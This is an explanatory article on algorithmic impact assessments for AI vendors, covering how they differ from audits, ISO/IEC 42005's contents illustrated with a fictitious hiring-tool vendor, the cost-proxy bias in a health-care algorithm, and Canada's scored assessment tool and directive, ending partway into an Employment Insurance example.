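# Algorithmic Impact Assessments as an Audit Tool for AI Developers and Vendors

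## What is an algorithmic impact assessment, and how does it differ from an audit?

An algorithmic impact assessment is a written examination of an AI system or other automated decision tool. It covers what the system is for, how it works, whom it affects, what harm it could do and what safeguards are in place. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants would describe the data behind the ranking, identify the groups of applicants it might disadvantage, and report how it tested for such disadvantages and what it changed as a result.

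"Algorithmic impact assessment" is a loose term. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an umbrella term for a range of processes and documents. For its assessments, Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on what it calls an "AI system impact assessment".

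An algorithmic impact assessment involves several parties. The developer builds the system and the vendor sells it; often they are the same firm, which EU law calls the "provider". The client (the "deployer" in EU and US law) buys the system and uses it on people. In the hiring case, the client is an employer and the affected people are applicants, who usually have no contract with the vendor and may not know the software exists. A regulator may set rules for the assessment or demand to see it. An auditor checks the system or the paperwork against written requirements, called criteria, and reports a finding.

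An "impact" is a measurable proxy for a harm. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessment in five other fields by the research institute Data & Society, gives a hiring example in which the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. The proxy can diverge from the harm. Harm also doesn't always come from error. A face-recognition system that works exactly as specified can still frighten people away from a protest.

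### Origins

Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on environmental impact assessments. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, federal agencies must study how a major project would affect the environment before they decide on it. Assessors compare the project with alternatives, including not building at all. Privacy law later adopted the same approach. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of new systems that handle personal information, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies and public bodies to carry out a data protection impact assessment when their data processing is likely to put people at high risk.

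The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, applied the idea to algorithms in a full proposal for public agencies. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed that each agency assess its own automated systems, including those it was about to buy, and let outside researchers review them. The agency would also tell the public about a system before acquiring it, take comments, and give people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use. They thought the European data protection version fell short because organisations did not have to publish it and it had no built-in role for outside researchers.

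The AI Now proposal put the duty to assess on the agency buying the software, not on the vendor. Vendors would mainly supply information. Reisman and colleagues wanted contracts to make vendors waive trade secrecy over testing, validation and "disparate impact" (a markedly worse outcome for one group than for another), and argued that the vendors most willing to disclose would win business. They also warned that, without oversight, agencies might complete the assessment and then ignore it. A year later, a bill in the US Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, would have moved the duty to companies above a certain size but let them decide whether to publish their assessments. A vendor that assesses its own product and keeps the result to itself fulfills one of the AI Now proposal's five elements.

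### How an audit differs

Sloane and Moss (2023) argue in *Assessing the Assessment* that audits and impact assessments, which are often mentioned together, complement each other but differ in important ways and produce different forms of accountability.

An auditor, as Data & Society describes the work, compares how a system functions with a benchmark and judges whether any gap is acceptable. The benchmark might be the developer's own technical description, a contract, a published standard or a regulation. Some audits are narrow. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a 2020 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, separates a bias audit, which looks only for bias, from a regulatory inspection, which covers compliance with rules generally. The plainest difference between an audit and an impact assessment is that an impact assessor starts without a fixed benchmark, and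 part of the job is to work out which effects count, for whom, and compared with what alternative.

Audits and impact assessments rely on different evidence because they answer different questions. An auditor wants outputs, logs, code and records of past decisions. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats the ability to give a model inputs and observe its outputs as the minimum access for an audit. An assessor relies more on design plans, intended uses, experience with similar systems and conversations with the people affected. Much of the assessment is a forecast, because nobody can measure a system's effects on people before it is used on them.

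Timing is a less reliable way to distinguish impact assessments from audits. Assessors mostly work before launch, while the design can still change, and many well-known audits took place after launch. But Diakopoulos also describes audits before deployment, and companies tend to commission human rights impact assessments only after something has gone wrong.

The organisation responsible for a system usually writes the impact assessment itself or hires consultants to do it. An auditor needs some distance from the people who built the system, even when both work for the same firm. When a product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos prefers the terms "evaluation" or "assurance" to "audit".

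Auditors of management systems (the processes an organisation uses to run itself) classify audits by how independent the auditor is. In a first-party audit the firm checks itself, in a second-party audit a client checks its supplier, and in a third-party audit a body independent of both does the checking. Some writers on algorithms use these terms differently. For Data & Society, a second party is an outsider whom the developer hires and gives access, and a third party has no formal tie to the developer and sees only the outputs, like the ProPublica journalists who analysed COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. An independent certification body paid by the vendor is therefore a third party in management-system auditing but a second party in Data & Society's usage, so a vendor that advertises a "third-party audit" could be using either definition.

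### Three meanings of "audit tool"

The term "algorithmic audit" also has no settled meaning, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). A law that uses the term may be referring to a self-assessment, such as an impact assessment, or to a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. Calling an impact assessment an "audit tool" is ambiguous in much the same way.

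A firm can use an algorithmic impact assessment to examine itself. Staff answer questions about the product's purpose, its data and the people it affects, and may find a problem they can fix before release. The firm doesn't have to show the result to anyone outside. The exercise can still be useful because, according to Data & Society, technology companies often know surprisingly little about their own deployed models, including the demographics of the training data. But it gives a client limited grounds for confidence, since the firm both chose and judged the evidence.

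An outside auditor can use the assessment as evidence about the product. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed throughout its life, and lists inconsistent documentation as an obstacle. A good assessment partly removes that obstacle. For example, if the hiring vendor writes that its software shortlists men and women at nearly equal rates, the auditor can ask for the data and repeat the calculation to reach a finding about the software itself.

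An auditor can also audit the impact assessment itself by checking it against written requirements for such assessments. These checks might cover whether the firm considered foreseeable misuse, consulted anyone, and revised the document after the last release. Because this kind of audit evaluates the document and the process behind it, a vendor can pass even if its ranking tool treats women unfairly. The assessment may even record the unfairness, along with a manager's signature accepting it. A client who reads that a product comes with an "audited impact assessment" therefore needs to know whether the auditor tested the product or only reviewed the assessment.

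### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Testing the product can also miss problems, as a health-care algorithm shows. US health systems and insurers use commercial software to pick patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

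The software did not use race. Its target, the quantity that its developers had trained it to predict, was the patient's medical spending over the year. A natural test of such a system is calibration: do patients with the same score R go on to have the same average outcome Y, whatever their race? In symbols:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The software roughly passes when Y is spending but fails when Y is illness. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients; in the top 5 percent of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Both results hold because health systems spend about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, and a score that accurately predicts spending reflects that gap.

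To estimate the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a version of the algorithm with no gap in health. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data to test different targets. The top-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore raised the Black share by much less than removing the disparity did in the simulation. The manufacturer reproduced the bias on about 3.7 million of its own patient records. It then worked with the researchers to test a target combining health and cost, which cut the measured excess of illness among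 Black patients by 84 percent.

A careful impact assessment would have begun one step before the calibration test. Whoever completed it would have had to state the purpose, finding the patients who most needed help, and the target, spending. They would then have had to justify using spending as a proxy for need in each group, which would have made the flaw easy to see.

An impact assessment could have found this flaw, but it would have been hard. Outside researchers found it by testing the scores against a better benchmark, and they had rare access to the software's inputs, target and results. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading products by how accurately they did so. An assessor from the same industry could have recorded cost as the standard measure without questioning it.

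### Why a completed form is not accountability

Even if an assessor had caught the problem, someone would still have needed the power to make the firm act on it. Data & Society uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

Environmental assessments go to a permitting agency, which can question the reasoning, ask for changes and refuse the permit. For example, when Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming in 2014, it hired consultants to write up the likely effects. The document then went to the Bureau of Land Management, and the public could comment on it.

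Data & Society drew on its five fields to identify ten components that every impact assessment scheme has to settle. The right-hand column lists some ways each can fail, according to Data & Society.

| Component | What it settles | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | The law or accepted norm behind the assessment | The mandate is too vague to enforce |
| Actors and forum | Who must answer, and to whom | The firm judges itself, or the forum has no power |
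| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment | Exemptions let firms avoid it |
| Time frame | When it happens, and how often | It comes too early, too late or only once |
| Public access | Who can read it | Secrecy, or technical language that few can follow |
| Public consultation | Whose views shape it | Consultation for form's sake |
| Method | How assessors foresee effects | Closed checklists that miss new kinds of harm |
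| Assessors | Who does the work | Conflicts of interest, or no access to the design |
| Impacts | What assessors measure | The measures leave some harms out |
| Harms and redress | What injured people can do | No channel back to those who run the scheme |

The forum matters most, because several of the other failures persist only when nobody has the power to object. A vendor that completes its own form and approves its own answers is both actor and forum. Data & Society acknowledges that such voluntary work has real effects, but says it does not amount to accountability. A law can create the same problem if it requires firms to demonstrate compliance but lets them decide how.

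Hiring an outsider and publishing the result does not fix this. In 2018 Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its role in the violence in Myanmar, from which over half a million Rohingya had fled. The consultants interviewed about 60 affected people and other stakeholders, and their report became public. But the report never used the word "refugee", and no outside body could make Facebook follow its recommendations.

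In commercial AI, the closest thing to a forum is often the client, who has real leverage because they can question the vendor and decline to buy. But clients look first to their own costs and legal exposure, and a rejected applicant or an overlooked patient has no part in the sale. A regulator that can levy fines is closer to the forum Bovens described. Commissioning an audit does not create such a forum either. Audits produce information, as Diakopoulos puts it, and someone with authority still has to understand and use it.

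## What does an assessment contain?

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, better known as ISO/IEC 42005, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards together, published it in May 2025. Clause 5 covers the process of running an assessment, and clause 6 covers the contents of the written document.

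As an example, suppose a vendor, Pellworth, sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a bank in Ireland uses it to decide whom to interview for branch jobs. Pellworth, the bank and all figures about them are fictitious. The entries below follow the order of clause 6.

### Scope, description, purpose and uses

The vendor first states which product, version and components the assessment covers, and its own role, for example as supplier of the data, the model or the finished product. Pellworth's assessment covers version 3.2 of its ranking model and the screen on which recruiters see the results. It leaves out a video-interview tool that the bank buys from another vendor. Pellworth should explain this omission, because an applicant whom its model ranks low may never reach the video interview. ISO/IEC advises firms to consider whether to assess interconnected AI systems together. A release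 record and a diagram of the connected systems are enough evidence for this entry.

The system description covers the system's inputs, its outputs and how people use them. Pellworth's tool reads a CV and six written answers and gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters see a list with the highest scores at the top. A good description also states the system's limits. For instance, this tool cannot check whether anything in a CV is true. Design documents should support the description, and an auditor who runs the tool should see it behave as described.

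Purpose is a separate entry, and an easy one to waste.

> Weak: "The tool uses AI to make hiring faster and find the best talent."
>
> Strong: "The tool ranks applications for branch jobs so that recruiters read the most suitable first. The score predicts whether recruiters at other firms would have invited the applicant to interview. Pellworth has no data on how well anyone later did the job. Until now the bank's recruiters have read applications in order of arrival and stopped when they had enough candidates."

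In the strong entry, Pellworth admits that it predicts recruiters' past choices, not good work. The health-care software that predicted spending instead of illness made the same kind of substitution, and here a reader can spot it without testing anything. The entry's last sentence also matters, because readers need to know what would happen if the project did not go ahead. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) explains that assessors measure an impact against that alternative. The technical specification of the training target and the bank's own hiring records should support this entry.

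The assessment next covers the system's uses. In the final draft of the standard, from January 2025, ISO/IEC defines an intended use as one the system is designed for and an unintended use as one it is not. The narrower term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use that the developer did not intend but that could easily result from the predictable behaviour of intended users. Ranking applicants for branch jobs is an intended use of Pellworth's tool, and ranking the bank's existing staff for redundancy is an unintended one. If a recruiter reads only the first fifty names, that is foreseeable misuse. Pellworth should say how it prevents each use it wants to rule out. A contract clause can forbid the redundancy ranking, but Pellworth will need usage logs to see how far recruiters scroll.

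### Data, models and the place of use

The standard separates information about the data, such as where it came from, from documentation of its quality.

> Weak: "Pellworth trained the tool on a large and diverse dataset of anonymised CVs."
>
> Strong: "Pellworth trained the tool on 212,000 applications to nine retail and call-centre employers in Britain and the United States between 2018 and 2023. Recruiters had invited 31,000 of these applicants to interview. Pellworth knows the sex of 81 percent of the applicants and the age of 64 percent. It has no record of disability. About 7 percent of the CVs lost some text when Pellworth converted the files."

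The gaps are the most useful part of the strong entry, because any reader can see from them that Pellworth has no basis for claiming that the tool treats disabled applicants fairly. As evidence, Pellworth should keep the permissions under which it obtained the applications, and the counts in a form that someone else can reproduce. Metcalf and colleagues point to two kinds of document that make this easier, datasheets and model cards, both of which Google research teams helped develop. Datasheets record how a training dataset was created, and model cards do the same for a model.

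Algorithms and models also have separate entries. An algorithm is a procedure, and a model is what the procedure produces after training on data. Pellworth buys a language model from another developer to turn CV text into numbers, then trains its own ranking model on those numbers. It can describe the ranking model fully, but it may have only what the supplier has published about the language model. It should record that information and not guess at the rest.

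An assessment should state which version of the system produced its test results. Pellworth tested version 3.1, the release before the one under assessment, on 20,000 applications that were not used to train the model, half of them from women. The tool put 21 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women in the top fifth, but only 11 percent of the people who had been out of work for more than a year. The evidence is the dated test report and the code and data needed to repeat the test.

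The entry on the deployment environment covers geography, languages, and the complexity and constraints of the setting. Pellworth trained its tool on British and American applications. In Ireland, the CVs list Leaving Certificate results, and some applicants went to school in Poland or Brazil. Pellworth's tests provide little evidence of how the tool ranks these applicants. A good entry would disclose this and report a trial on the bank's own past applications. It would also describe working conditions, because a recruiter with two minutes per application will rely on the score more than one with ten. Pellworth can learn about these conditions only by watching recruiters work.

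### Who is affected, and how

ISO/IEC defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, can be affected by it, or believes they are affected. The standard distinguishes those directly affected from other interested parties.

> Weak: "Users: recruiters. Affected groups: job applicants of all backgrounds."
>
> Strong: "About 9,000 people a year apply to the bank. Around 900 have been out of work for more than a year, mostly women who were caring for family. Others at risk are people who write English as a second language and people whose disability makes written answers harder. Pellworth interviewed 14 applicants, including five the bank had rejected, and spoke to the recruiters' union. A disability organisation declined to take part."

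The phrase "all backgrounds" doesn't tell a tester which groups to check. The strong entry names three for Pellworth to check, and the refusal at the end shows a client where the assessment is weak. Pellworth should support the entry with interview notes, a list of everyone it approached, and a record of what it changed afterwards. If it changed nothing, an auditor should ask why.

The entry on benefits and harms is the most important part of the document. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the assessor considers positive and negative effects in areas that include fairness, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability and the environment, and judges how large and how likely each effect is. Turning those judgements into a level of risk is a separate step. The assessor should also state who benefits and who is harmed. Pellworth's tool lets the bank answer applicants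 in five days instead of three weeks, which helps both the bank and the applicants. The harm falls mostly on people with career gaps, who under version 3.1 reached the top fifth just over half as often as applicants in general.

Objectives can also conflict, and CMS lists such conflicts among the things to document. To test whether the tool disadvantages disabled people, Pellworth would have to ask applicants about disability, which would intrude somewhat on their privacy. Either choice may be defensible, but the assessment should show that Pellworth made one.

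System failures and foreseeable misuse have their own entry because a tool can do harm both when it breaks and when people use it badly. For example, if a CV loses its employment history in conversion, the tool scores the applicant low, and nobody notices because recruiters rarely reach the bottom of the list. Pellworth should trace each failure to the person it harms. An incident log is good evidence, and so is a test in which staff deliberately feed the tool damaged files.

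The last entry lists the measures taken.

> Weak: "Pellworth monitors the tool for bias, and a human always makes the final decision."
>
> Strong: "Version 3.2 no longer uses the time since an applicant's last job. When Pellworth repeated the test, the share of applicants with a long career gap who ranked in the top fifth rose from 11 to 16 percent. The bank's recruiters now also read 50 randomly chosen low-ranked applications a month. Pellworth's head of product reviews the figures every quarter and will suspend the tool at the bank if the share falls below 14 percent."

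The weak entry may be true, but a recruiter who reads fifty names out of four hundred makes a final decision about only those fifty. For every claim in the strong entry, an auditor can look for evidence: a release note, two test reports, a log of the random readings, and a named post whose holder can be asked about them. The strong entry also shows a shortfall, since 16 percent is still below 20, and someone at Pellworth should have signed to accept it.

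### Running the assessment

Clause 5 covers how a firm produces an assessment and keeps it current. ISO/IEC recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release, with updates as needed. In practice, each firm sets its own timetable, taking account of the law, its contracts and the system's risk.

According to the final draft, a firm can use a shorter assessment to sort its systems and fully assess only those it considers high-risk, provided that it documents what "high-risk" means and what triggers a full assessment. This saves effort on low-risk systems such as spam filters, but it also lets a firm avoid full assessments by defining "high-risk" narrowly. A client who hears that a product "did not require" an assessment should therefore ask for the definition.

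The firm also sets thresholds for restricted and sensitive uses, which need extra care. A restricted use is constrained by laws, company policies or contracts. A sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants, can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. CMS explains that firms should base their thresholds on legal requirements, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and write down what happens when a use crosses one. Pellworth might decide that any use affecting whether someone gets or keeps a job must go to a review board before sales staff can offer it.

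The ISO/IEC draft then divides responsibility for the assessment into separate jobs, including setting the scope, finding resources, talking to interested parties, reporting the results and arranging approval. The people doing these jobs need the right experience and access to the information. The draft suggests consulting people such as researchers, lawyers, security staff and labour representatives, as well as marketing and sales staff. Including the last two is sensible because sales staff may know better than engineers how clients actually use a product.

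The team then carries out the assessment, analyses and records the results, and sends them for approval. According to CMS, the organisation should specify who signs and when it needs outside validation. CMS writes that organisations "must" take several of these steps, but the ISO/IEC draft only recommends them, using "should", so a vendor that skips one has not broken a rule.

After approval, the firm should consider a new assessment when certain things change. These include the system's users, purpose, data or performance, the law or a contract, and the places or sectors where the firm operates. The draft puts reassessment before the change goes live, so if the bank wants to rank internal candidates for promotion, or opens branches in Portugal, Pellworth should reassess first. That order works only for changes the firm chooses. Pellworth's supplier might update the language model without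 much notice, or the tool's performance might slip because different people have started to apply. Pellworth would discover either change only through monitoring, while the tool was already in use.

### The annexes

The five annexes that follow are optional guidance. Annexes A and B connect the assessment to two other standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk. Annex D helps a firm coordinate the assessment with others it may already carry out, on privacy, security, human rights, the environment or finance. For instance, Pellworth's privacy assessment should already describe the CV data, and that description should match the one in the impact assessment.

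Annex C is a two-page taxonomy of harms and benefits. CMS describes it as a template for working through a system's effects objective by objective, from accountability and fairness to security and environmental impact. It prompts an assessor to consider fairness, for example, but the assessor still has to think of specific issues, such as career gaps, unaided.

Annex E is a sample template of about seven pages, which firms can adapt. In the January 2025 draft, its headings run from general information to foreseeable misuse, much like clause 6, but there is no separate heading for measures. CMS's description of the published template also lists nothing after benefits and harms. A vendor that copies the headings unchanged should therefore record, beside each harm, what it did about it.

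### What other templates add and omit

Many templates for AI impact assessments existed before ISO/IEC 42005. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) searched academic databases and the web and wrote to 242 organisations for *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*. By September 2021 they had found 38 documents that gave practical guidance on assessing AI. Sixteen came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies, and five from companies and industry groups. The documents typically centre on a questionnaire or checklist. Many call for consulting stakeholders, and most suggest ways of reducing harm.

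The documents agree less on which harms to look for. Human rights came up most often, followed by ethical issues (such as bias) and privacy. Fewer documents had a dedicated discussion of safety or security, and fewer still covered the environment. Effects on employment came up only once or twice. So did the system's accuracy, which means a vendor could have followed a template from this collection without reporting how often its product was wrong. Only one document distinguished short-term risks from medium- and long-term ones.

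Stahl and colleagues also noticed that most of the documents open with the benefits of AI and treat the assessment as a way to keep those benefits while managing the downsides. This leaves little room to consider whether people would be better off without a particular system. The ISO/IEC introduction also starts with "the promise of great benefits" before turning to concerns. Environmental assessments include the option of not building at all, and an AI template could do the same.

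Canada's federal questionnaire adds a fixed numerical score, which ISO/IEC leaves to each firm. Its questions include whether the stakes of the decisions are very high and whether their effects are reversible. Metcalf and colleagues reported in 2021 that Canadian critics found a scored yes-or-no form shallow because it did not require makers to explain how the system worked or which metrics they had used. In Pellworth's case, the form would have recorded that the stakes were high but not what the system's score predicts.

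Templates for fundamental rights assessments start from the law. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) sets out a model in which the assessor first describes the need for the system and what it does, then examines the state of fundamental rights in that setting, including existing checks, and identifies the areas at risk. The Dutch interior ministry's template, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), has the same focus. For the bank's applicants, this approach replaces a vague worry about unfairness with a question about a specific right, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. It covers technical matters more narrowly, because some problems, such as a data-security flaw, may not affect fundamental rights.

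Microsoft developed its template after discussions with internal collaborators, to keep its products in line with its own principles for responsible AI, according to Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*. The researchers developed their own template more openly, drawing its contents from the EU AI Act, a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, and revising it over five versions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. They built it around a specific use of a system, because a model that is harmless in one use may be dangerous in another.

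Bogucka and colleagues tested their template by filling it in for an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. Eight practitioners from that company and five compliance experts compared the result with a report in the usual format and judged the new one more complete and broader in coverage. They rated both reports highly adaptable to other uses and roles. The test measured readers' opinions of a finished report, not whether the template would help a team find a harm it had overlooked. The layout of a form does seem to matter, though. In a study that Bogucka and colleagues cite, students playing roles in an organisation used three different templates, and the design affected how they saw the risks and who they thought was responsible for potential harm.

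Other templates differ less. The EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI and UNESCO's ethical impact assessment cover similar topics, according to *Impact Matters!* (2026).

### When the impact is not the harm

Metcalf and colleagues raise an objection that a longer list of topics would not resolve. They argue that an impact is only a proxy for a harm, so people have to construct it by agreeing on what to measure. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate the level of pollutants in a river rather than the illness or ruined crops that follow, although those harms are why the pollution matters.

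The substitution is useful because officials can compare and act on numbers, but it also steers attention toward harms that can be measured. Researchers have developed good measures of statistical disparity between the groups that US employment discrimination law protects, so assessors are likely to find those disparities. Assessments tend to leave out harms for which nobody has a metric, and Metcalf and colleagues argue that the people who suffer most are the least likely to show up in the figures. Pellworth would have routinely reported the two-point gap between men and women, but it found the much larger career-gap problem only because someone decided to look for it.

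Metcalf and colleagues use a tool from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show how proxies can accumulate. The tool helps officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate in person. It predicts whether a child will be reported again if the county does not investigate, and whether the child will end up in foster care if it does. Both outcomes are proxies for abuse that record what neighbours and officials do. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks has argued that if those people treat some families unfairly, the tool learns to do the same. An assessor who checked only how accurately the tool predicted foster placements would add a second proxy to the first. Pellworth's tool has the same weakness because it learned from recruiters' invitations.

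Judging whether an assessment is adequate is circular, a problem Metcalf and colleagues call the "assessor's regress". A firm has to check whether the assessment detected the possible harms, but it finds out what those harms are by doing an assessment. Metcalf and colleagues think the way out is for engineers, social scientists, regulators and affected people to agree on an adequate list of harms, in front of a forum that can demand changes. For the same reason, they doubt that a regulator can settle the list alone, and that doubt would apply equally to a standard's taxonomy of harms.

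That is a lot to ask of a vendor with a release date. Stahl and colleagues report a worry that companies may face a duty to identify and mitigate every conceivable risk. Numbers also have a virtue that the objection can obscure, which is that an auditor can recalculate them. So a template should probably keep its metrics and make the assessor write down, next to each one, the harm it stands for and what it misses. Part of Pellworth's might look like this:

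| Harm to the applicant | What Pellworth measures | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone returning from caring for family loses the chance of a job | Share of people with long career gaps in the top fifth | People who hide the gap, and what happens after the interview |
| A rejected applicant cannot find out why | Days taken to answer requests for an explanation | Applicants who do not know that a tool ranked them |
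| Many employers use the tool, and the same person ranks low with all of them | Nothing yet | The whole harm, since each employer sees only its own applicants |

A form built around metrics would leave out an entry like the third row because there is no number to put in it. Metcalf and colleagues warn that algorithmic harms are often spread out in this way. A fourth column could name the people who agreed that each measure was good enough. Pellworth could not honestly list only its own staff there. It would need to go back to the applicants, whom it could reach using the addresses the bank has.

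## How are the answers turned into a level of risk?

ISO/IEC leaves scoring to each firm, but Canada's federal government uses a fixed formula. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete a scored questionnaire before a new automated system makes or supports official decisions about people. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I (little to no impact) to Level IV (very high impact), and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

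### Points for risk and points for safeguards

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that runs the scheme, publishes the scoring rules. According to its web page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last dated October 2025, the questionnaire has 65 risk questions in six areas, worth up to 169 points in total. The examples in the right-hand column paraphrase the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

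| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Does the project attract intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Is the algorithm a trade secret? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Which fields does the decision concern? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Are the effects of the decision reversible? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the system use personal information? |

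Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover mitigation. Four are about consultation and carry 10 points. The other 37 carry 65 points and cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes logging the system's recommendations and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

Officials at the Secretariat set a question's points by judging how much it matters relative to the others, according to Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a 2024 article for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. The use of personal data, for example, adds points. The weights are therefore policy judgements rather than values derived from records of past harm. Anyone can inspect them in the tool's public code repository, the Government of Canada's *aia eia js*, where each answer's label includes its weight. The label "item1-3" means the first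 answer to a question, worth three points.

The decision area has one question with eight checkboxes, for fields such as health services, immigration and licensing. The area's maximum score is eight points, which suggests that each box adds one point. If so, a decision in a criminal investigation adds no more points than a decision about a commercial fishing licence, and the difference in seriousness has to be scored in the impact area. There, the department uses a four-step scale, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", to rate the decision's possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things.

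### From points to a level

The risk points add up to the raw score. The mitigation points matter only if they reach 80 percent of their maximum, which is 60 points out of 75. At that point, the department takes 15 percent off the raw score:

Current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is below 60

Current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation score is 60 or more

Percentage = 100 × current score ÷ 169

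Level I runs up to 25 percent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 to 100.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90. That is 53 percent of 169, which is Level III. With 60 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, which is Level II, but with 59 the system stays at Level III.

The discount changes the level only for systems that score slightly above a boundary between levels. It moves raw scores of about 44 to 49 from Level II to Level I, about 86 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and about 128 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. A system with all 169 risk points would still be at Level IV, because its discounted score would be 85 percent of the maximum.

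Anyone who recalculates a score can have trouble with rounding and with the mitigation threshold. The published bands use whole percentages, so a raw score of 85, which is 50.3 percent, falls between Level II and Level III, and the scoring page gives no rule for rounding. The 60-point threshold depends on the version of the questionnaire, so an auditor should use the maximums for the version that produced the score. If a revision raised the mitigation maximum from 75 to 77, for instance, a department would need 62 points, and a system with a raw score of 90 and 61 mitigation points would stay at Level III.

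Departments complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the second result. Many of the mitigation questions therefore have two wordings. At the design stage, a team answers whether it *will* test its data for bias, and before launch, whether it *has* a process for doing so. The early score is therefore based partly on measures the team only plans to take. After launch, the department has to review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Adding the safeguards that a level requires does not lower the level. To lower it, the department has to complete a new assessment with updated answers.

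### What each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the requirements for each level. The table summarises those in the 2023 text. "Gender-based Analysis Plus" is a Canadian government method for examining how a policy's effects differ by sex, gender and other factors such as age, disability and ethnicity.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
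|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, for common results | Individual, for each refusal of a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
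| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Plan for system failure | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring outcomes, consulting the department's lawyers and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

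The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. The changes strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, and the questionnaire gained more detailed questions and more space for explanations. Duties still increase with the level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, whose section numbers match the amended Directive, has the same minimum numbers of experts as the table and asks for two independent reports at Level IV. It also keeps the plans for system failure at Levels III and IV.

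An earlier draft of the amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use those records to correct problems. It also proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how the system was fair and effective, and send it to the Secretariat before launch.

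The biggest step is from Level II to Level III, where a human must make the final decision and the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, must approve the system. For the system with a raw score of 90, both requirements apply if the department has 59 mitigation points but not if it has 60.

### A published assessment: Employment Insurance

Canada's Employment Insurance programme pays benefits to people who lose their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department that runs the programme trained a machine-learning model to sort old claims by whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" claims and concentrate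 on the others, while officers spot-check a random sample of the closed ones.

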